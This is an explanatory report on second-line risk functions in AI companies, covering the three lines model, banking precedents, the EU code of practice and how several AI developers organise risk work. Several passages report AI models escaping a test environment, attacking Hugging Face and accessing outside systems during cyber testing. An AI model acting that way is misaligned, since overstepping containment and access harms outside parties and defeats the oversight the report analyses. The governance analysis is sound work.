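# Second-line risk functions in AI companies: setting the standards by which product and research teams measure and limit risk

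## What a second-line risk function is

A second-line risk function is a group within a company that sets the rules by which other teams measure and limit risk, and checks whether those teams follow them. The name comes from the three lines model, a way of dividing risk work that is common in banking and several other industries. In a company that trains general-purpose AI models (a model developer), the other teams are the researchers who build the models and the product staff who sell access to them.

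Take a release decision. A research team has trained a model that writes software well, and the product staff want to put it on sale in three weeks. A model that writes software well may also help an attacker break into computer networks, so somebody has to find out how much help it gives. The team has a test for this, a set of one hundred simulated break-ins. With one attempt per task, the model completes 12. Then a colleague allows ten attempts per task and adds better tools, and the model completes 31. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

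Both results were obtained honestly, but the company still needs to know which one counts, who should run the test, and what score is low enough for a release. Somebody has to settle these questions by rule, preferably before anyone has seen a score, because more testing won't answer them.

### The three lines in a release decision

The research and product teams are the first line. They create and own the risk, and operate the controls on it, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code. Risk staff outside those teams are the second line. In the example, they would write the rule that sets the number of attempts per task at ten, state the highest score at which a release may go ahead, and question a result that looks too good. Internal audit is the third line. Auditors check whether the rule made sense and whether both groups followed it, and they report to the board of directors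 rather than to the managers who want the launch. The board decides how much risk of this kind the company will accept.

The best-known version of this scheme comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013) sorts staff into three lines by what they do with a risk. Operational managers own and manage it, risk and compliance functions oversee it, and internal audit gives independent assurance, which is a checked statement the board can rely on. The paper's diagram places financial control, security, risk management, quality, inspection and compliance in the second line. The three lines serve the board and senior management, who are not part of any line.

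In July 2020 the IIA dropped "defense" from the name, reasoning that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as guarding against harm. Its 2020 paper also redefined the lines as roles, which one department or even one person may combine. Under this model, a governing body sets the company's appetite for risk, gives management responsibility and resources, and establishes an internal audit function. Management holds both the first-line and second-line roles, which a company may blend or keep separate. The 2013 paper favored separation more firmly, describing risk management as normally strongest with three separate lines, though it allowed for combining them in exceptional situations, especially in small organizations.

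On July 8, 2026, the IIA replaced the 2020 text, which had received small wording updates in 2024, with a new statement. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page, the new version is written mainly for boards. In *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, an accounting firm's summary, Mims (2026) finds that the core structure is unchanged and that the second line still provides expertise, guidance, monitoring and challenge. He adds that second-line staff should be far enough removed from the first line's work to notice patterns and emerging risks.

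The second line is part of management, not an internal regulator. The 2013 paper calls second-line functions "by nature management functions" and concludes that they cannot give a board truly independent analysis. The IIA's later text says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. A chief risk officer who reports directly to the board gains some independence but is still a manager.

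The IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, an explainer from December 2020, describes second-line staff who determine limits and set policy as "in the kitchen making sausages". Writing a measurement rule, as in the release example, is the same kind of work. A risk officer who has chosen ten attempts per task cannot afterwards give the board a disinterested opinion on whether ten was the right number, so somebody in internal audit or outside the company has to do that.

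The first line also keeps ownership of the risk. If the model goes on sale and helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the head of product is accountable, even though the risk staff wrote the test and accepted the score. The IIA takes this position even for regulated financial institutions, where the law may require risk officers to report separately to the board. One practical reason is that the first line can change the model, tighten the filter or delay the launch, while the risk staff mostly can't. Also, if ownership passed to whoever wrote the rule, a product team could treat a passed test as the end of its duty and stop looking for dangers the test misses.

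### What second-line staff do

The IIA's lists of second-line work, including the nine-item list in the 2013 paper, mix tasks that require quite different powers. It helps to distinguish four of them.

Setting standards and policy means deciding how teams must measure a risk and what result they must reach. Advising means helping teams meet those standards, for example by explaining a new law or suggesting a better design for the filter. Monitoring means tracking whether controls work, reports are complete and teams fix known faults on time. Challenging means disputing a particular claim, for instance by asking why the research team tested a version of the model that refuses most questions about hacking, when a determined user could get round the refusals.

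This report focuses on standard-setting because the second line's other tasks depend on it. People who monitor teams need a standard to check their work against. Without a rule to cite, someone who challenges a team's decision is only setting one employee's opinion against another's, and in the last week before a launch, the employee responsible for the launch tends to win.

People disagree about whether the second line should set standards. Marks, a long-standing critic of the three lines model, argues in his 2026 commentary *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* that a risk function exists to support decisions. Its staff may recommend policies and standards, he says, but management and often the board have to approve them. Banks can give the risk function a larger role. NOBA, for example, states that its risk control and compliance functions develop and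 maintain its risk policies and methodologies, and enforce the framework built on them.

The two positions seem mostly compatible, since one is about who approves a standard and the other is about who writes it. The risk staff can be the only people who write a measurement rule, and the rule can still bind the product team because someone senior to both groups has approved it. The arrangement would fail if the head of product could edit the draft.

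Marks raises a second difficulty relevant to AI companies, which is that some departments do both first-line and second-line work. An information security team, for example, runs its own controls (first-line) and also advises and challenges other teams (second-line). A safety research group would likewise do both if it built a model's filter and then wrote the rule for judging filters. The 2020 wording allows this, but the group would be writing the rule by which its own filter is judged.

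### Policy, standard, procedure and control

Companies use these words loosely, but the differences between them matter once people have to obey the documents. The table gives a working definition of each, and of risk tolerance, from which the others should follow. The examples continue the release case, again with made-up numbers.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The most risk the company will accept, stated where possible as a probability and a severity | At most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that the model enables a break-in costing over $100 million |
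| Policy | A rule about what the company will and will not do, and who decides | No team may release a model until the risk staff have accepted its test results |
| Standard | A binding document that fixes what teams measure, in what unit, by what method, how often and with what statement of uncertainty | Teams run the hundred break-in tasks on every new model, with ten attempts per task, and report the share completed with a margin of error |
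| Procedure | The steps by which a team carries out the work | The test engineer loads the model, starts the run, checks the log for crashes and files the results |
| Control | Any measure that lowers a risk | A filter that blocks requests for attack code |

The board sets the tolerance, which the IIA calls risk appetite. The second line drafts the policy and the standard. The first line is responsible for the procedures. In the 2013 paper, mid-level managers design them and supervise the employees who follow them.

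The distinction between tests and controls is not sharp. The same paper describes procedures that themselves serve as controls, and the IIA's current glossary counts as a control any action by management, the board or others that manages risk and makes the company more likely to reach its objectives, which would include a compulsory test. It is still useful to distinguish the two, because a filter lowers the risk by itself, whereas a test lowers it only if somebody acts on the score.

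The tolerance is about harm in the world, but the standard is about tasks completed in a simulation, and the table doesn't connect the two. Somebody has to argue that if a model completes fewer than, say, 20 of the tasks, the yearly chance of a very costly break-in stays below one in a thousand. The definitions don't supply that argument, and a company can have all five documents in good order without having made it.

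### Where the model came from

Nobody seems to know who invented the three lines model. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, which proposes applying the model to AI companies, Schuett (2022) mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control, and dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank supervisors, suggested a similar approach in 1999. The first explicit mention probably came in 2003, in either a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl.

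The financial crisis of 2007–2008 made the three lines model popular. Failures of risk management had helped cause the crisis, so supervisors paid more attention to chief risk officers and boards' risk committees, and began to recommend the model by name. Schuett notes that many risk professionals first heard of the model then.

He reports two surveys of how widely the model is used. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organization followed the IIA's version. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said they had implemented the model, and the share was 96% among financial institutions.

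These figures probably overstate somewhat how common the model is. The 75% leaves out respondents who did not know the model, and the 88% comes from three neighbouring countries. Both surveys questioned internal auditors, who have a professional interest in a model that gives them their own line. A company can also have three lines on its organization chart while the first line runs everything in practice. Still, the surveys leave little doubt that the model is ordinary practice in finance. By contrast, Schuett found no mention of it in large technology companies' filings with the US securities regulator or in their other publications.

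### Why separate the rule from the team, and what it costs

The research team in the example gains from a release. Its members want to see their work in use, the company wants the revenue, and a competitor may launch first. The team therefore has a motive to prefer a test that yields 12 over one that yields 31.

This can happen without bad faith. There are decent arguments for one attempt per task: most users give up quickly, ten attempts cost ten times as much, and the better tools aren't part of the product. There are also decent arguments against it, mainly that a serious attacker will not give up quickly. But the people weighing these arguments want a particular answer.

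A lenient measure is also harder to spot than a missed target. When a model exceeds a fixed limit, the report shows the failure. When a team picks an easy test, the report shows a pass that looks like any other. So moving the release decision from the team to the board isn't enough, because a board that receives only the number 12 will still base its decision on the wrong number.

The closest evidence comes from banking. Schuett cites Arndorfer and Minto, who wrote in 2015 that first-line staff facing a trade-off between profit and risk have historically had incentives to put profit first. *Risk management and internal audit*, a paper from the UK's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, cites a 2013 finding by the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. The commission found that the three lines had failed partly because banks blurred them, and partly because front-line staff,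 whose pay depended on revenue, had higher standing than compliance, risk and audit staff. This supports separating the lines, but it also suggests that formal separation is not enough. However, the finding is an inquiry's judgement and does not rest on a comparison between banks that separated the lines well and banks that did not. Bankers' pay is also an imperfect guide to what motivates AI researchers.

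Separating risk staff from product and research teams does not remove their commercial motive to favor a launch, because they still work for the same company and depend on the same revenue. But they are less involved in launches, and nobody judges their performance by whether a launch happens on time.

The drawback is that the risk staff know only what the researchers tell them. The researchers who trained the model know which tools raise its score, which test tasks resemble its training data, and where it behaves oddly. Zhivitskaya, whose 2015 work Schuett cites, observed that a second line may not realize that it sees only what the first line chooses to show. Arndorfer and Minto add that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge what they see.

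People who know less can write a rule that is too strict and delays a harmless model by a month. They can also unknowingly write one that is too lenient. Suppose the risk staff settle on ten attempts per task and think this is strict, but the research team has an internal tool that nobody thought to mention, and with it the model completes 60 of the hundred break-ins. The reported score is still 31. The board now receives that score as the result of an independent standard, and the directors will probably trust it more than they would have trusted the team's own 12.

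## How AI companies divide risk work today

Companies that train general-purpose AI models organize risk work in different ways. Anthropic puts one officer in charge of its whole risk policy. OpenAI relies on an advisory group and several subject specialists, Google DeepMind uses councils of senior staff, and Microsoft has a central office that writes rules for product teams. Outsiders learn about these arrangements mostly from safety frameworks, the policies that developers publish on severe risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The frameworks are usually clearer about who approves a release than about who would set the details of a test, such as giving a model ten attempts per task in the simulated break-ins.

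AI companies' approaches to risk work can be compared by who sets the measures, who runs them, who checks the results, and who decides what to do about them. The vocabulary of the three lines is less useful for this comparison. For instance, the term "second line" does not appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), though some Anthropic staff clearly do second-line work.

### Anthropic's single officer

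Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has worked under version 3.4 of its policy since July 8, 2026. The company commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers its publicly released models and any internal model that poses markedly higher risks than earlier ones. The report describes how the models could contribute to a catastrophe, gives the test results and safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

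Anthropic's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees meant to protect the company's public mission. The board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

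The Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest thing Anthropic has to a chief risk officer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, traces the post to the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources and receives reports of breaches. Those are second-line duties, but the officer also approves decisions to develop or release a model, and so both interprets the rules and applies them to launches. Anthropic partly guards against this conflict by letting staff report a suspected breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and by requiring that complaints about the officer reach a board member.

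In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, then the chief technology officer. Someone at that level knows which tools raise a model's score and is hard to mislead, but Kaplan also helps lead the work he is judging. Banks try to avoid having one person do both, and Anthropic seems to have accepted it in exchange for expertise.

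Anthropic's policy largely lets the experts who do the assessment choose the tests. Before October 2024, it specified some evaluations in advance. Anthropic then replaced these with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from a dangerous level of capability, arguing that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In the same revision, it dropped a rule that set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test. Anthropic instead required staff to match the effort a likely attacker would make, but the current version no longer includes this requirement.

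This flexibility is defensible, because a fixed test can become useless within a few months as models improve. The drawback is that the experts who choose the test also run it and write up the result. Colleagues can object, but under the policy they comment on a draft report, after the test has been scored.

Anthropic's (2026) revision history, on the policy's web page, lists several shortfalls that an internal review found in the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late. More seriously, some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, which means giving a model several attempts and counting the best. Here a real company faced the choice between one attempt and ten from the release example, and it apparently did not intend to make the model look better. Anthropic judged a large underestimate unlikely and said it had begun tracking such gaps.

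Anthropic's current policy requires regular internal reviews and, about once a year, a check by an outside party. The outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions about risk were right. A full external review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

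Anthropic has since gone somewhat beyond this minimum. In October 2026 it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, independently assess its models and safety practices, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary by thezvi from the same month, lists METR as questioning the method of a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. An outside group thus did what a second line is supposed to do, which is to challenge the method separately from the conclusion.

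Company leaders still set some risk rules themselves. In an essay on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times noted that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay. He said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time.

### OpenAI's advisers and decision-makers

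OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly than Anthropic does. Its main rulebook for severe risks is the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several departments oversees the framework and recommends how strong a model's safeguards should be.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets duties for two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create new ways of causing severe harm, so the safeguards must be in place during development. The group reviews whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can recommend a release, further testing or stronger protection, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating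 our Preparedness Framework*.

This division is fairly ordinary under the three lines model, in which management makes the decisions and second-line staff challenge them. We learn less from it about measurement. A group of senior leaders can review a score of 31, but it probably depends on specialists to design the test behind that score.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go further than the law requires. Anthropic also keeps separate documents for its legal duties. When a company has both kinds of document, risk staff have to make sure that a product team doesn't satisfy the legal one and overlook the stricter voluntary one. eWeek's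 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee had the power to delay a launch over safety concerns. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the company's nonprofit board and this committee in September 2026. He is also a non-voting observer on the commercial arm's board, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. A day after joining, Christiano said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an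 acceptable level.

A director who says this in public is at least not there to reassure investors. But directors mostly see what management sends them, so the committee needs someone inside the company to assemble an overall picture of risk. In August 2026, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI still had a team to do this.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness with base pay of up to $555,000. On February 3, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked in AI safety at Anthropic, had taken the job. Tang (2026) reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* that the duties in the listing included ensuring that OpenAI developed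 and deployed its systems safely.

An earlier holder of the post, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down weeks before the news became public and taken a new role in the company as an intern, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety was also leaving, and an executive in charge of both research and safety teams was to take over the role, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026).

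In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, the company's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, and several other journalists relayed the claim. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, Scandinaro was staying at the company to work on self-improving AI systems.

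OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) and an update to Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) carry the statement in identical words. Constantin added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work. She also acknowledged that she should have asked the company for comment before publishing.

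According to Constantin, nobody disputes that OpenAI assigned biological and cyber risk to separate senior people. OpenAI and the newspaper disagree over whether those people still form a team. OpenAI is right if a team needs only a shared boss, but the newspaper may well be right if a team also needs its own staff, common methods and a leader with no other job. OpenAI's statement doesn't name a new head of preparedness, though doing so would have helped to settle the question.

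OpenAI's record makes the newspaper's version more plausible but doesn't prove it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI closed the team earlier in 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. According to Adnkronos, OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety-related teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

When companies split risk work by subject, a specialist in biological risk can sit with the people building the filter and hear about their problems sooner than a central team would. Risk staff are then less likely to see only what the first line chooses to show them.

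Dividing the work by subject makes results harder to compare or combine. Suppose the cyber lead allows ten attempts per task and the biology lead allows one. Each sends a score to the Safety Advisory Group, but the biology score may be lower only because the model had fewer attempts. Other risks don't fit into one subject. The attack on Hugging Face required hacking skill, a test environment that failed to contain the models, and models that went where they weren't supposed to go. A cyber specialist might study the hacking and assume that someone else was covering the rest.

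On OpenAI's account, Jain would have to spot this. She could if she has staff who set common methods and look across subjects, but if she only receives reports from three leads, the company has three risk assessments and nobody whose job is to combine them. It is also unclear how her post relates to that of the executive who Chen said ran both research and safety. If that executive is above her, the company-wide view of risk reaches the top through someone who is also responsible for research progress.

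On paper, Anthropic handles this part better, because each of its risk reports must contain an overall assessment as well as one for each threat. Somebody therefore has to combine the findings every few months, however the company is organized.

### Councils, a central office and automated reviews

Google DeepMind relies on groups of senior staff. In April 2025 it described a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council under co-founder Shane Legg, which advises on risks from future, highly capable systems. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 listed both, along with a Google-wide Trust & Compliance Council, as bodies that might approve the response when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. Google did not say which would act in a given case.

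Google DeepMind has since extended the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found it unclear which of the company's internal bodies could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Councils can give a company a broad view of risk because they see projects from many teams. But members who have other demanding jobs will struggle to rerun a suspicious test, and if three councils share a decision, each can reasonably expect another to make it.

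Microsoft comes closest to having a central group write the rules that other teams follow. Its Office of Responsible AI maintains a company-wide Responsible AI Standard, whose second version Microsoft published in June 2022. The standard sets 17 goals, each with requirements. Product teams must complete an impact assessment early in a system's development and update it as the system changes. They must also tell the central office about certain sensitive uses, such as those that could cause physical injury or affect someone's access to a job or a loan.

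This gives Microsoft a common procedure across very different products, but teams define many of the metrics and release criteria for their own systems, so the measurements differ. Some of this is unavoidable, because no single error limit suits both a speech recognizer and a coding assistant. But the product team then decides how hard its test is, as the research team in section one did when it allowed a single attempt. The central office would have to examine that decision to notice that the test was too easy.

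Meta has moved much of its review work to software. In May 2025 NPR, the US public broadcaster, reported on internal plans to automate up to 90% of the company's product risk assessments, which cover matters such as privacy and harm to minors. Previously, human reviewers had to approve product changes before launch. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases immediately receives a decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements to meet. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements.

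Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. Documents NPR saw suggested that the company was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization and told staff that standardized automatic reviews had replaced much of the manual work.

Automation could in principle help a second line by applying the same rule to every product, leaving a record, and freeing reviewers to spend their time on the hard cases. However, the software can assess only what the product team enters in the questionnaire. A team that hasn't noticed a danger won't mention it, and no reviewer is there to ask follow-up questions. The process also depends on correctly sorting products into low-risk and complex ones at the start, which is itself a judgment about risk.

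### How outside assessors rate these arrangements

The most detailed comparison is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They recorded the supporting text and their reasoning for each score, so that a company or another researcher can dispute a particular judgment.

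Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined best score was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. There the two figures were 20% and 75%. Stelling and her colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas methods for analyzing the risks of frontier AI are still being developed. If so, governance should be among the easier things to fix.

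Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. In many frameworks, the researchers could not tell who made the final decision or could veto it.

These scores rate companies' documents, which may not reflect what the companies do. Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer supported by a central office, yet its framework scored only 25% on the criterion about a risk officer. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company has no risk officer. It is better evidence that the company hasn't publicly committed to keeping one, which matters if it may reorganize soon.

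The study's criteria also reflect a particular view of good practice. They come from a risk management scheme that Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors, developed earlier with others, and a developer could argue that some practices from nuclear power suit AI poorly. The authors acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that they checked whether commitments were present without rating their quality. Some results are also out of date. Anthropic completely rewrote its framework in February 2026, so its 34% score applies to the earlier version.

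The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a more recent assessment in its Summer 2026 index. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other four, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed.

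These grades are limited evidence of how companies organize risk work, because three of the four indicators behind them concern whistleblowing and only the fourth concerns a company's structure. The organization of risk work counts toward a different grade, for safety frameworks, where Anthropic led with a B-. That grade rests on four headings with the same names as SaferAI's main dimensions, so the two assessments overlap and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

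In their written recommendations, the reviewers urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits, and Meta to set up audits of its framework. They found no procedure at xAI linking a breached risk threshold to a deployment decision.

The recommendation to OpenAI would give an advisory group a veto. This goes further than the three lines model, which lets management overrule its advisers. The evidence also predates the July 2026 reorganization. Since then, the more pressing question may be who supplies the group with comparable results.

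### Who does what

The table describes the four tasks as far as public documents and reports allow. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta are partly based on material from 2022 to 2025, and the row for Meta covers only its product reviews.

| Company | Who sets the measures | Who runs them | Who checks the results | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, under a policy that the board approves | The same experts, with some outside testers | Colleagues who comment on the draft, and outside reviewers in some cases | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the trust |
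| OpenAI | Apparently the subject specialists, under a framework that the Safety Advisory Group oversees | Apparently the specialists' teams | The Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear below the level of the framework | Unclear | Councils of senior staff | Councils or executives; the final authority is unclear |
| Microsoft | The Office of Responsible AI sets requirements, and product teams choose many of the metrics | Product teams | Reviewers of impact assessments, and the central office for sensitive uses | Mostly product management |
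| Meta | Unclear | Product teams, through a questionnaire | An AI system in most cases, and human reviewers for complex ones | Mostly the product team, once it confirms that it has met the requirements |

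## Giving the function its mandate, reporting line and staff

A second-line risk function needs a mandate, a document in which the board and chief executive set out what the risk staff may decide, whom they answer to and what they may see. Without one, a senior person who dislikes the rule about ten attempts per task can get it dropped. AI companies can mostly write the mandate as they please, but they can draw on an EU code of practice that describes a suitable division of roles, and on a much more detailed one that a US bank regulator published in 2014.

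### What the law and the EU code ask for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models. Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice or demonstrate compliance in some other way. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

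The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers severe risks. Companies that sign it agree to allocate four roles, which closely match the board and the three lines.

| Role in the code | Who would hold it | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | The governing body, which belongs to no line |
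| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development, and the managers below them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development | Second line |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate | Third line |

A signatory that fills all four roles in this way, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to comply. A company with another arrangement isn't automatically in breach but would have to explain why its arrangement works equally well. The ban on combining risk oversight with research is the part most likely to cause trouble. Anthropic, for example, made its chief science officer its Responsible Scaling Officer. If it also named him as its executive for support and monitoring, it would not fit the presumption.

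The code is less clear about who runs the tests. Owners manage the processes for assessing risk, but the support and monitoring role includes "conducting risk assessments". The hundred simulated break-ins could fall under either description. A company can reasonably assign them to the research team or the risk staff, but the mandate should specify which, because otherwise each group may assume the other has tried the better tools.

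Signatories also agree that their management bodies will oversee the resources given to people in these roles, including staff, money, information and computing power. The commitment on independence is weaker, because the European Commission lists suitable incentives and "sufficient independence" for risk assessors as examples of a healthy risk culture, so a signatory could point to other signs instead. Few companies face these expectations, as the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

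California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific about roles. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that includes their internal governance practices for carrying it out. A company could satisfy that requirement with a risk officer, a council or something else, as long as it described and followed the arrangement.

### The fullest precedent, from banking

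The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC, supervises national banks in the United States. After the 2008 financial crisis, it began telling large banks informally what it expected of their risk management, and in 2014 it issued those expectations as written guidelines, known as the heightened standards. They apply to banks with average assets of at least $50 billion. The guidelines mostly use the word "should", but the agency can take action against a bank that falls short.

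The guidelines call the first line "front line units". A unit belongs to the front line if it is accountable for one of seven kinds of risk, such as credit or operational risk, and does at least one of three things: works to earn revenue or cut expenses, provides operational support for delivering products to customers, or supplies technology to other units that the guidelines cover. Accountability counts whether or not the unit created the risk (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Simpson Thacher discusses OCC Guidelines for Bank Risk Guidance*, 2014).

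This definition is wider than most people's idea of a front line. A bank's technology department can be in the front line even if it never meets a customer or takes a trading position. By the same reasoning, an AI company's safety team would be in the front line if it were accountable for a filter that the product depends on, even though the team brings in no revenue and wants the model to be safe.

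An AI company that borrowed the definition would have to extend it to research groups, which may train a dangerous model long before anybody plans to sell it. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a test environment, not a product. The company could cover these groups by adding "trains, modifies or runs a model" to the three activities.

To protect the second line, or "independent risk management", the guidelines require the board or its risk committee to approve the framework under which that function works and the chief risk executive's appointment, removal and pay. This executive sits one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to the board and its committees. No front-line executive may oversee a risk unit.

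They also settle this report's earlier argument about who writes the rules. The risk unit designs the framework, the board approves it, and front line units must follow the risk unit's policies. Front line units still write policies and limits for their own activities, and these must be consistent with the bank-wide ones.

The most useful provision for an AI company is probably the duty to report disagreement. The risk unit must tell the chief executive and the board if its assessment differs significantly from a front line unit's. It must also tell the board if its assessment differs significantly from the chief executive's, or if the chief executive fails to hold front line units to the framework. A risk officer who goes to the board about the chief executive is therefore carrying out a written duty, which is easier to defend afterwards than a personal decision to complain.

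The guidelines don't give the risk executive a veto, so they rely on the board hearing about the disagreement and being willing to act on it.

### Whether the precedent still stands

The regulator now thinks it applied these standards too widely. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets. The number of covered banks would fall from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight*. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* says 31 organizations would fall to five, perhaps because one organization can own several banks. The comment period closed in March 2026, and the regulation still had the $50 billion threshold in late August.

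The agency objects to the guidelines' cost and "extreme prescriptiveness". It argues that a smaller bank could design a framework that suits it better, leaving its directors more time for their main duties. It would keep the standards for the largest banks and expects the others to maintain robust risk management. The proposal therefore suggests that copying the whole rulebook into an AI company would be a mistake, but it doesn't conclude that independent risk staff are useless.

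Critics also say that examiners have paid too much attention to policies and documentation and too little to risks that could ruin a bank. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC issued a final rule, effective November 2, that ties formal enforcement against unsafe practices to material financial harm. The rule doesn't lower the standard of prudent risk management that banks must meet, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine “Unsafe Or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

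AI companies could easily repeat the mistake by writing an impressive mandate and then testing models badly. But process matters more for them than for banks. A bank examiner who distrusts the paperwork can look at capital, liquidity and losses. Nobody has an equally settled measure of how likely a model is to help someone cause a catastrophe, so a board has to judge that risk in large part by whether the right people chose the test and saw the results.

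### Who should do second-line work

Schuett gives the most direct account of how these roles would apply in an AI company. He puts research leads and product managers in the first line, with the executive in charge of research or product ultimately responsible. He advises against splitting that responsibility between executives, because each could then feel less responsible. The second line would consist mainly of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. A chief risk officer would be accountable for the whole risk process and would report to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

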